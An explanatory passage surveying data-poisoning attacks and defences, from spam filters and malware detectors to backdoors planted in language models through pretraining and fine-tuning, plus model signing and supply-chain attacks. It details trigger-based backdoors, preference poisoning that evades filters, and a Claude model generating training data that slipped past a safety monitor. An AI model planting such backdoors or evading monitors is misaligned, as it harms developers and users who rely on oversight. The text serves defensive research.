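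The test also discards good data that appears only once. In the marketplace, an honest seller's own photograph may exist on a single page, while a picture that fraudsters stole and reused appears on dozens. The operator must decide when two pictures count as the same. Exact hashes miss resized copies, and an attacker can fool looser comparisons such as perceptual hashes. Agreement across sites is therefore more useful for choosing which items to inspect than for approving them automatically.

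Graf and colleagues propose comparing each page with its copy from an earlier crawl and treating it as riskier if new comments have appeared. The earlier copy is only a rough reference and cannot work like a hash check, because legitimate pages also gain comments between crawls. But the comparison shows the operator which text visitors have added. The operator can filter that text more strictly or leave it out, and keep the rest of the page.

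## Spam and malware filters: screening data that users and attackers both supply

Every incoming email is new, so the operator of a spam filter has no approved copy to compare it with. The filter also has to keep learning, because spammers change their wording, and the best examples of the new wording are the messages they send. Makers of malware detectors, which separate harmful programs from harmless ones, have the same problem. Both have to screen each item by its content, its source or its effect on the model.

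### The SpamBayes experiments

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested how little malicious mail it takes to ruin a spam filter. They used SpamBayes, a free program with more than 700,000 downloads, and assumed that an organisation retrains it regularly, perhaps weekly, on everyone's mail. The attacker could write anything in the body of a message but had little control over its headers. The filter always learned the attacker's messages with their correct label, spam.

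SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Apart from a smoothing step, the score is

*s* / (*s* + *h*),

where *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *h* is the share of legitimate messages that do. The filter combines the scores of a message's most telling words and labels the message legitimate, spam or unsure.

Suppose the training mail has 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "plumbing" appears in 5 spam messages and 45 legitimate ones. The word's score is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.009) = 0.10, which suggests legitimate mail. If an attacker sends 101 spam messages containing "plumbing", the score rises to about 0.70. Most words are rare in any mailbox, so 101 messages that each contain a whole dictionary would raise thousands of scores.

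The researchers tested this attack on a public collection of real email. They added 101 attack messages to 10,000 training messages, so the attacker controlled 1 percent of the training mail. Each attack message contained 90,000 words common in online discussion groups. The retrained filter misclassified 36 percent of legitimate mail. Users would then have to search their junk folders or turn the filter off, and either way they would see more spam.

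The figure of 1 percent understates the size of the attack because the attack messages were so long. At 2 percent of the training messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other training mail combined. An operator could weaken this version of the attack by limiting how many words the filter learns from each message, although Nelson and colleagues note that an attacker could adapt to checks on message size.

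A focused attack needs far fewer words. To stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid, a dishonest contractor could send the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and employees. The researchers put 300 such messages into a mailbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30 percent of the words in the target email, the filter changed its label for 60 percent of the targets, though the researchers tested only 20.

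### False reports to Gmail

The attackers in these experiments could only add mail that the filter learned as spam. Gmail users can also report a message as "not spam", so a spammer with Gmail accounts can supply false labels as well as mail. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) of Google described how advanced spammer groups regularly reported large amounts of spam as legitimate to shift the filter in their favour. There were at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not report how much any of them changed the filter.

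The article recommends limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data. Before releasing a new filter, the operator should run it silently alongside the old one on the same mail and check where they disagree. The new filter must then correctly classify a "golden dataset", a trusted test set of known attacks and normal content. Gmail also combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so a spammer who skews one classifier still has to get past the others.

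### Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson and colleagues proposed screening each message by its effect on the filter, a method they called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). It works as follows:

1. Draw a small training set and a separate test set from mail with known labels.
2. Train a filter on the training set and count how many test messages it classifies correctly.
3. Add the candidate message to the training set, train again and count again.
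4. Repeat with several different draws and average the drop in correct answers.
5. Reject the candidate if the average drop is larger than a chosen threshold.

Here is an invented example with 50 test messages and a threshold of 5.5:

| Candidate message | Correct without it | Correct with it | Drop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam containing a whole dictionary | 45 | 38 | 7 | Reject |
| Ordinary spam | 45 | 43 | 2 | Keep |
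| Spam aimed at one future email | 45 | 45 | 0 | Keep |

The last message passes because nothing in the test set resembles the email it is meant to block.

The published test of RONI used five draws of 20 training messages and 50 test messages. Each dictionary attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. RONI therefore caught every dictionary attack message without flagging any of the 120 ordinary spam messages, but it could not distinguish focused attack messages from harmless ones. The small training set made detection easier, because one message has a larger effect among 20 than among 10,000, where its effect would be hard to detect.

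The team later ran a larger test with mailboxes of about 1,000 messages. RONI again caught every dictionary message. It caught 7 percent of focused messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25 percent when the attacker knew them all. It also rejected about 3 percent of harmless mail. After screening, the filter's accuracy on legitimate mail fell from 97 to 95 percent, but the share of spam it recognised rose from 80 to 87 percent, perhaps because some ordinary messages had made spam harder to recognise.

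The method requires a lot of computation. With five draws, an operator who receives 10,000 messages a night would have to train 50,000 small filters. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) points out that the number of filters grows in proportion to the training data. In the larger test, RONI made training about 100 times slower. That slowdown may be acceptable for a filter that counts words, but it would be impractical for a large neural network.

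Targeted RONI, a variant, measures only the candidate's effect on a particular target. It can catch focused attacks, but *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) notes that the defender must know what the attacker wants misclassified. Operators can sometimes guess this and choose their test data accordingly. A company that expects bids could include old bids in its test set, and the online marketplace could include listings from honest sellers whose rivals have attacked them before.

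The test set also has to be clean. Nelson and colleagues drew their test mail from the same pool as their training mail, so poison already in the pool could have distorted the comparison. A trusted test set avoids this problem, but *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) warns that trusted data may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a defender with enough of it could train on that data alone. A spam filter could not rely on the same trusted data for long, because verified mail soon goes out of date.

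### Outlier removal, contributor limits and delay

Outlier removal takes less computation than RONI because it doesn't train a new model for each candidate. The operator measures how far each example is from the others and discards the most distant ones. This would catch an email containing 90,000 different words, but it fails when the attacker makes the poisoned examples look ordinary.

Some poisoned examples look so ordinary that a search for outliers would miss them. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, studied an attack whose examples form a tight cluster near the average of a class. They looked for examples that were suspiciously close together, and two of their four methods found all the poison in two image datasets without false alarms. However, they designed these methods for that one attack, and a different attack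 might not leave such a cluster.

Limits on how much each contributor can supply work without examining the content. Suppose the marketplace receives 10,000 reports a night and accepts at most five from each account. An attacker who wants to supply 1 percent of them needs 20 accounts instead of one. The marketplace could also give each further report from the same account less weight. If the second report counts as half a report, the third as a third and so on, 100 reports from one account count as only about five.

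Both rules make an attack more expensive, but how much more depends on the price of an account. Bursztein notes that such limits have encouraged a black market in accounts and internet addresses. The limits also do little against a crowd whose members each report once, and they reduce the influence of honest users who report a lot of fraud.

The operator can also wait before training on new data. During a week's delay, victims may complain, moderators may close fake accounts, and a burst of similar reports may become obvious. Carlini and colleagues proposed a similar waiting period for Wikipedia snapshots. Waiting slows the response to new threats, however. A filter that retrains weekly on data at least a week old would always be missing the most recent one to two weeks of spam. Delay also does not help against poison that nobody notices in the meantime.

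These measures complement each other because they use different evidence. RONI might reject a dictionary email from a new account that is still under the contributor limit, and the limit might stop a focused campaign that passes RONI. An attacker with many old accounts and a narrow target could still get past all of them.

### Correctly labelled poison in malware detectors

Companies often train malware detectors on programs that outsiders submit. An attacker can plant a backdoor by submitting harmless programs that share an unusual pattern. If the detector learns to associate that pattern with harmless programs, the attacker can add it to malware to avoid detection. This is called clean-label poisoning because the company labels the submitted programs correctly, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

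In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) developed a defence that did not need a trusted dataset. They argued that experts must examine security data closely to verify it, which costs much more than checking ordinary photographs. They also tested an existing method that erases what a neural network has learned and then retrains it on clean data. With a clean set 5 percent the size of the training set, the method reduced the attack's success rate from about 65 to 30 percent. Increasing the clean set to 10 percent still did not stop the attack completely.

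Their own defence assumed that poisoned examples would be few and would share the attacker's pattern. They reduced each example to the features that mattered most to the classification (4 of about 1,100 for network traffic), because an effective backdoor usually uses those. They then grouped the examples labelled harmless by similarity and treated the largest group as clean.

The researchers then trained a model on that group and all the examples labelled malicious. They measured its error on each remaining group, added the groups with the lowest error and trained again, repeating this until they had added 80 percent of the groups. The poisoned groups tended to be among those left over, which the researchers either discarded or "patched" by replacing the important features with values from the accepted data.

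They tested the defence on traffic from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, with between 0.1 and 5 percent of the training data poisoned. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 51 to 88 percent of the time against one common type of model. Discarding the suspicious groups reduced this to between 0 and 6.5 percent, and patching to between 0 and 11 percent. Patching generally kept the model more accurate because it preserved more of the data.

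Results were more mixed for Windows malware. Discarding reduced the attack's success rate from 25–99 percent to 6–21 percent, but the model then flagged about 2 percent of harmless files, a serious problem for a security company because each false alarm can interrupt a customer's work. Patching lowered the false alarm rate to about 1.6 percent but did not stop the attack. When 2 percent of the data was poisoned, the attack succeeded 68 percent of the time with patching and 59 percent without any defence. These figures average only two runs for each of two attack strategies.

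Severi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the defence could spread the pattern across less important features. The poisoned examples would then be less likely to form a group, but the backdoor would probably also work less well.

### Poison that makes screening harmful

Screening can also make a model worse than leaving the poison in. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied regression, in which a model predicts a number, such as a fair price for a listing on the marketplace. They designed poison that balanced the damage to the model against the risk of detection. They tested it on four datasets, including loan interest rates and house prices, and varied the poisoned share from 0 to 45 percent.

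TRIM, one of the defences the researchers tested, trains a model, keeps the examples that fit it best, retrains on those and repeats. This works when the poisoned examples fit the model badly. But many poisoned examples close to the clean ones can gradually pull the model toward them, until the clean examples fit worse and TRIM starts to discard them. In an artificial test case, TRIM began to miss poisoned examples when they made up about 24 percent of the data, even though the researchers had given it their exact number.

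Against the stealthiest attacks on real data, most of the defences produced larger errors than using no defence. The test's settings may explain part of this. Several defences require a preset share of data to reject, and the researchers set it at 40 percent for every level of poisoning, so those defences discarded many honest examples when little of the data was poisoned. A spammer would also struggle to control 45 percent of a large filter's training data. The researchers had in mind systems such as networks of identical sensors, where one flaw can expose many devices.

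They proposed a defence called BayesClean, which estimates the model's uncertainty and rejects examples that fall too far from its predictions relative to that uncertainty. It does not need an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned, and it did better than most other defences when more than about 20 to 30 percent was poisoned. DUTI, an older method that uses a small trusted set, also did well on most datasets, but it did poorly on house prices, where it had only eight trusted examples, compared with 101 for loans.

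An operator can check for this kind of harm by training one model on the screened data and another on the full unscreened data, then comparing them on a trusted test set. This requires only two training runs, far fewer than RONI. If the screened model does worse, the screening may be removing good data. A better score does not rule out a backdoor.

### New threats look like poison

New kinds of spam look unusual to a filter, but so can poisoned data, so a strict screen may remove the examples that the filter most needs to learn from. The RONI team warned that their method could do this. If a new scam imitates ordinary invoices, training on it may at first make the filter more likely to flag real invoices. RONI would then reject the scam because accuracy dropped, even though the user who reported it had labelled it correctly.

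In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2024), Yudin, Reddy and colleagues tested whether existing tools could separate new data from poison. They trained models to recognise botnet traffic, leaving out one application or one type of malware each time so that its traffic would be new to the model. In the ordinary test, a poison detector called DUBIOUS caught 96 percent of the poisoned examples but was wrong on 32 percent of all examples, mostly because it flagged harmless traffic. Its overall error rate rose to 72 percent when the researchers introduced Gmail traffic that the model had never seen.

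CADE, a tool for detecting data drift, measures how far a new example is from the known groups. In tests on Android apps, it could not reliably separate poisoned examples from new kinds of malware, because both were scattered among the known groups. If an operator retrained on everything such a tool identified as new, poisoned examples could enter the training data along with the useful ones.

Yudin and colleagues added random changes to each example and measured how much the model's output moved. Their method assumes that the model already contains the backdoor. If the changes damage the trigger, the output should shift sharply. In one test, it moved by about 225 percent for poisoned traffic, 150 percent for the unseen Gmail traffic and 25 to 75 percent for familiar harmless traffic. The best cut-off across their traffic tests was between 140 and 160 percent, close to the average for the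 unseen Gmail traffic, so the method might also reject much harmless new data.

Since automatic tools confuse poisoned examples with honest but unusual ones, an operator can hold unusual examples for a person to review instead of deleting them. If the marketplace's screen flags 3 percent of 10,000 nightly reports, a reviewer would have 300 to check, which would take five hours at one minute each. Grouping similar reports and checking a few from each group would take less time, but an attacker could hide a poisoned report in a mostly honest group.

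When reviewers confirm a new type of fraud, the marketplace can add some examples to the training data and others to its trusted test set. New examples that help the classifier recognise that fraud would then improve its test results, so RONI would be less likely to reject them. This is harder with malware, because an expert may have to analyse each program to tell whether it is a new threat, a harmless oddity or poison.

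## Language models: why a few poisoned documents are hard to filter out

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment that undermined the assumption that large language models are safer from poisoning because they train on so much data. In the spam and malware experiments, the attacker usually controlled a noticeable share of the training data, often about 1 percent. Large language models first learn from a huge collection of general text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining, and most attackers could supply far less than 1 percent of that text.

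### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per weight, a common rule of thumb, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double that number of tokens per weight.

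The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions to plant a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total. They compared each model's output with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

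The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1 percent of the training text, or about 155,000 documents of the same length for the largest model.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, and added poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger appeared. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. They got similar results with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A possible reason they mention is that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text.

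Gibberish is easy to measure but of limited use to an attacker. Anthropic restricts the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex behaviour needs more documents, whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training (the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant), or how well any filter would have worked. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the models were much smaller than the leading ones, and that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

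### Later tests of the result

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent run an attacker's command. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to train them as agents that run commands on a computer.

The backdoor survived the clean post-training. When 0.1 percent of the pretraining text, about half a million documents, was poisoned and the trigger was ordinary text from the user's own request, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5 percent. With the rare trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, it fell to 1.4 percent, in a single training run. No run used 250. These results suggest that a complex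 behaviour takes many more documents to implant than gibberish does, though even a low success rate could matter if many people use the agent.

Graf and colleagues found that post-training did more to weaken another kind of poison. They pretrained models on data in which 0.1 percent of the tokens came from poisoned text favouring one company over a competitor. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, the poison raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. Larger models kept less of the effect, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. Graf's team planted a general preference and Hu's team planted a command tied to a trigger, so neither result shows how model size affects all kinds of poison.

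*SilentCall* (2026) describes a test of whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. It covers 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, and adding clean examples did not prevent it. Near the minimum number needed, the outcome varied by chance from run to run, and the model's error during training did not reveal the backdoor.

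The rule does not hold for every attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, an attack described below, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the share mattered. Plausibly, this is because clean documents rarely contain a backdoor's trigger and so do little to counteract it, whereas Phantom Transfer spreads its signal thinly over ordinary answers, where clean answers of the same kind can dilute it. Operators cannot know in advance which kind of poison they will face, so they cannot rely on a large amount of clean data to protect the model.

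### What a good filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer has 10 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter that catches 90 percent of the poison and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good documents. The filter removes 225 poisoned documents and leaves 25. It also discards

0.01 × 9,999,750 ≈ 100,000

good documents.

Only about one in 445 flagged documents is poisoned, and reviewing them all by hand at one minute each would take about 1,670 hours, compared with five hours for the marketplace's 300 flagged reports. Instead, the developer could discard everything the filter flags. This may be an acceptable loss for web text, because developers already throw away most of the pages they collect, but it would be more serious for a small set of expert-written answers.

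The poison that the filter misses is the greater problem. In this example, the 25 remaining documents are well below the 100 that failed in the study by Souly and colleagues, so the filter would probably stop a gibberish backdoor. But an attacker who knows the catch rate can submit more. If the filter catches a fraction *c* of the poison and the attacker needs *k* documents to get through, the number to submit is

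*k* / (1 − *c*).

With *k* = 250, the numbers are as follows:

| Share of poison caught | Left if the attacker submits 250 | Submissions needed for 250 to remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 250 |
| 50% | 125 | 500 |
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.25 | 250,000 |

These are averages, and they assume that the filter is equally likely to catch each poisoned document. One attacker's documents may resemble each other, so the filter might catch nearly all of them or nearly none. Many similar submissions may also attract attention. But an attacker who can test documents against the filter can submit only those that pass, and the catch rate that the developer measured on older attacks is then a poor guide to how many it will catch.

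Ordinary data cleaning, meant to improve quality, also removes some poison. Graf and colleagues estimated a 0.13 percent success rate for poisoning through web comments, so getting 250 documents into the final dataset would take about 190,000 attempts. Most would fail because the page had no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300 posts, assuming the sites' spam protection let them through. The filters mostly rejected low-quality pages and had little ability to recognise the attack. Of the pages that reached them, 5.5 percent of those with poison passed, compared with 7.2 percent of those with their original comments.

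### Phantom Transfer

The calculation above assumes that a filter can find something wrong with a poisoned document. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested poisoned documents that may contain nothing for a filter to find. They had one model write short answers to ordinary questions under a hidden instruction to favour a particular person, country or religion, then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the favoured subject. A second model fine-tuned on the remaining answers still picked up the preference.

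The main experiments used four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom) and a standard set of 52,000 instructions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B, and asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite leader, country or religion. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target. After training on poisoned answers, GPT-4.1 named the target in 33 to 80 percent of its replies, even though the researchers had first removed a random tenth of the data.

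That random removal was one of the 11 defences they tested and served as a baseline. The others included searches for unusual word frequencies, language models that judged each answer, and four methods that looked for odd groups or outliers in numerical summaries of the text. Some defences had information that no real operator would have. One judge received a full description of the attack and its target but flagged at most 5.8 percent of the poisoned answers. The basic judge, without that information, flagged 7.8 percent of a clean dataset.

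The researchers also trained a classifier on real examples of the poison to sort answers into five groups, one clean and one for each of the four targets. It was right about 30 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Filtering with it stopped the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 Mini but not the other three.

Another defence was to have a different model paraphrase every answer, which should remove any signal that depends on exact wording. Some of the resulting reductions in the attack's effect were large, although Draganov and colleagues describe them as marginal. For GPT-4.1 Mini, mentions of Reagan fell from 78 percent in the random-removal baseline to 24 percent with paraphrasing. For GPT-4.1, they fell from 80 to 60 percent. In one of the eight combinations of model and target, the attack became stronger. Paraphrasing often weakened the attack, but an operator could not rely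 on it to remove the preference.

The attack also had weaknesses. The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers, which is realistic for a dishonest supplier but not for an outsider who contributes a few examples. In a separate test, including clean answers weakened the effect. Questions with many possible answers transmitted the preference much better than narrower ones. With 5,000 of the most open-ended questions, the model named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20 percent for moderately open-ended ones. The attack's strength also varied unpredictably. Data favouring Reagan worked on 96 percent of questions for Qwen3-14B but only 6 percent for Gemma-4-12B.

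A version with a trigger, in which half of the 50,000 training examples were poisoned, also survived paraphrasing and the fully informed judge. The researchers thought the answers looked harmless but did not formally test whether human reviewers could find a pattern. They tested only short answers and preferences, so their results do not show that an attacker could hide every kind of behaviour this way.

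### Data that looks harmless on its own

People designed Phantom Transfer, but *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic automated the search for an attack. They asked a Claude model to produce fine-tuning examples that would pass a safety monitor like the ones the company uses, yet leave a small research model misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions. Claude could test its examples against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately made the contest one-sided and never deployed the resulting models, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. The experiment still shows why an operator should keep its filter private and limit how often outsiders can test data against it.

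Examining a model's internals does not necessarily reveal which training data is harmful. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two sets of false training data, one of which made models more misaligned than the other. A detector that measured the model's internal response to the data gave both sets similar scores, including for a trait labelled "evil".

Screening can also fail because it examines data separately from the other data the model will train on. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. Their poisoned data was 5,000 lists of numbers, written for a user with a particular name by a model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and a model trained only on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, written without that instruction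 for other users or for users who gave no name, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time when the name appeared and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

Their explanation is that the name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so the model cannot learn from those lists which one predicts German. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the best predictor. The effect required a trigger absent from the clean data, clean examples similar to the poisoned ones, and a minimum number of poisoned examples, about 500 in one set of runs.

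The team found a weaker version of the effect with harmful behaviour, using examples of a model cheating on simple tasks, each with an instruction that asked only for a passing score. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time when that instruction was present, up from 4.3 percent before training. When four-fifths of the training data was clean, the figure rose to 15.7 percent. The language experiments covered only fine-tuning, on two small models, so it is unclear how much this matters for large ones.

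Operators should test a new batch of data together with the data it will join, because a trial run on the batch alone, or a check of each example separately, could find nothing wrong. Features that identify a source, such as a distinctive template, could act as triggers, so Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing them before mixing datasets, though they have not tested this.

### Combining filters with other defences

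The filters that failed against Phantom Transfer still did well against cruder attacks. Without knowing the attack, the word-frequency search and the language-model judge each caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset, although the judge also flagged 6 percent of the other examples. With a description of the attack, a judge caught every poisoned example in four more datasets, while the word search caught all of them in one dataset and none in another. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages to improve their training text. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false or biased claims survived because a faithful rewrite keeps the meaning.

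There is good evidence that filters stop crude poison, but weaker evidence that they raise an attacker's costs. The latter rests on calculations and simulated comments, since nobody in these studies tried to get poison past the combined defences of a live site and a working developer.

Provenance records could help when the text itself shows no sign of poisoning. If an operator knew which model wrote a set of answers and what instructions it had, the hidden instruction in Phantom Transfer would be obvious. A dishonest supplier could falsify that record, but the operator could still use its own records of who supplied what to find and remove everything from that supplier later. Hu and colleagues, Graf and colleagues, and Draganov and colleagues all recommend provenance, but none measured how much poison it would stop.

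**Limits on each source** have the same gap in the evidence, and their effect depends on whether they cap a percentage or a number of documents. A cap of 1 percent per source would still allow 100,000 documents out of 10 million, 400 times the 250 that the gibberish backdoor needed. A cap of ten documents per website would force an attacker to use 25 sites to place 250 documents, or 250 sites if a filter also caught 90 percent of them, though the attacker could post in the comment sections of existing sites for free. A percentage cap is more useful against poison that depends on its share of the data, as Phantom Transfer does. The experiments on that share support the idea indirectly, but they did not test a cap as a defence.

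**Tests of the trained model** have produced mixed results. Draganov and colleagues questioned their poisoned models directly and had another model judge the replies. The judge flagged every test of the models that openly preferred Reagan, but also 30 percent of tests of an unpoisoned model. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones in either case. Hu and colleagues found that general ability tests did not reveal their backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3. An operator can also scan the finished weights for signs of a backdoor, or try to remove poison by further training.

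**Checks on the model's actions** do not depend on finding the poison. Hu and colleagues recommend running an agent with few permissions, asking a person to confirm risky commands, and screening each command before it runs, but they did not measure these defences. The *SilentCall* study proposes a two-stage check on tool calls, the requests an agent makes to other programs. A fast classifier examines every call and sends the most suspicious ones to a slower language model that judges their purpose. In the study's test mix, the classifier passed on 42.9 percent of the calls.

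## Signed model weights: what a signature proves and what it misses

An operator that keeps hashes of its model files can check that the live service loads the version it tested. A customer who downloads another company's model also needs to know that the hashes came from that company and not from an intruder. A digital signature links the files to their publisher.

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a common format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

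### How OMS signs a model

1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder. This includes the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which holds the rules for splitting text into tokens.
2. It writes the files and their hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. One signature therefore covers every file.
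4. It can also record the signature in a public log, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone change old ones.
5. Before loading the model, the recipient checks the signature with the matching public key, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing does not alter the model. The recipient must finish verifying the signature before loading any of the model because, as Microsoft points out, an attacker can hide malware in a model file so that the malware runs as soon as a program loads the file.

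Suppose the online marketplace signs its fraud classifier after testing, and an intruder then changes one of the two weight files on the live server. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on the server | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 3b90 | 3b90 | Match |
| Tokenizer | c41d | c41d | Match |
| Weights, part 1 | 92e7 | 92e7 | Match |
| Weights, part 2 | 5fa8 | e016 | Fail |

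If any hash doesn't match, the server rejects the whole model and keeps running the previous version. The intruder could change the last hash in the manifest to e016, but then the signature would no longer match the manifest. They could sign the new manifest with their own key, but the server accepts only the marketplace's key. The server should also reject a model that includes a file not listed in the manifest, since the extra file could contain code. A file damaged by a faulty disk would also fail the check.

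Signers can avoid long-lived keys, which an intruder could steal, by using OMS with Sigstore, an open-source signing system. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training program first proves its identity with a token from a login service. Sigstore then issues a certificate for that identity, valid only long enough to sign one model, and puts the certificate and the signature in the public log. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the recipient's software then checks that the signature matches the manifest, that the certificate belongs to the expected signer and that the log contains the entry. These checks work even after the certificate has expired.

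The log makes it visible when a rogue insider releases a model under the company's name, but it does not block the release, although Sigstore presents it as a way to stop one. Someone therefore has to watch the log. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to check it for unexpected uses of their identity, and says Sigstore is developing a program to do this. A company that wants to keep its signing activity private can run its own copy of Sigstore or use ordinary keys, but this leaves outsiders with no public log to watch.

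### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Maloney and Parikh's *Securing AI Supply Chains* explains that Cohere, a language model developer, signs the models it hosts on Hugging Face. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that signs each model automatically during upload. The prototype uses the uploader's account as the identity, and access rules determine who may sign for an organisation.

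NVIDIA signs models just before publication, and the Kaggle prototype signs them at upload. If someone changes the weights between training and upload, Kaggle signs the changed version. Sigstore recommends signing inside the training workflow, so that any later change invalidates the signature. If signing is tied to an account, anyone with a stolen login, like those the intruder found at Hugging Face, can also produce valid signatures.

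The site that hosts a model can verify its signature and display the result, which users can trust or check for themselves. Neither NVIDIA nor OpenSSF reports how many users check. NVIDIA's catalogue displays a "Signed" badge on the model's page, but the badge cannot show whether a customer's copy has changed since it was downloaded. Under NVIDIA's instructions, the customer also downloads the model, the signature and the public certificate from the same service. An intruder who controlled that service might be able to replace all three, so a customer is safer using a copy of the certificate saved earlier or obtained another way.

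Many people run a quantized copy of a model instead of the files the publisher signed. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. This changes the weight files, so their hashes no longer match the original manifest. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". Whoever makes the copy can sign it, but the customer must then trust that person as well as the publisher. If the conversion always gives the same output from the same input, the customer could repeat it on the signed original and compare hashes.

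### A hijacked build system

A build system is a set of programs that turns source code into a software package and publishes it. Many also sign a provenance record, which identifies the project and workflow that produced the package. SLSA, a public specification, suggests a format for these records. Signed records make it hard for an outsider to publish a fake package from another machine, but they offer little protection if the attacker controls the real build system.

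In June 2026, Microsoft's threat researchers reported an attack of this kind, the Miasma campaign. According to SecuriTricks' *Preinstall to persistence* (2026), which summarises the findings, the attackers compromised the build pipeline of a Red Hat project and used it to publish 32 malicious packages, in more than 90 versions, on npm, the main public store of JavaScript software. The project's normal workflow released the packages with authentic provenance signatures. When a developer installed one, it stole credentials for GitHub, npm, several cloud providers and Kubernetes.

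*Coordinated AsyncAPI Supply Chain Attack* (Prabhu, 2026) reports a related attack on 14 July, in which three packages from the AsyncAPI project contained malware but had valid provenance records. The attacker gained permission to change one branch of the project's code, and the project's own workflow built and published the result, without a stolen publishing token. The malware started when a program loaded the library, so a ban on installation scripts would not have stopped it, though such a ban would have stopped the June packages from running their code.

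The provenance records in both attacks were accurate, since the named workflows had produced the packages. A customer who verified the records would have confirmed where the packages came from but not whether they were safe. The software company SolarWinds had the same problem in 2020, when intruders inserted malware into an update before the company signed it.

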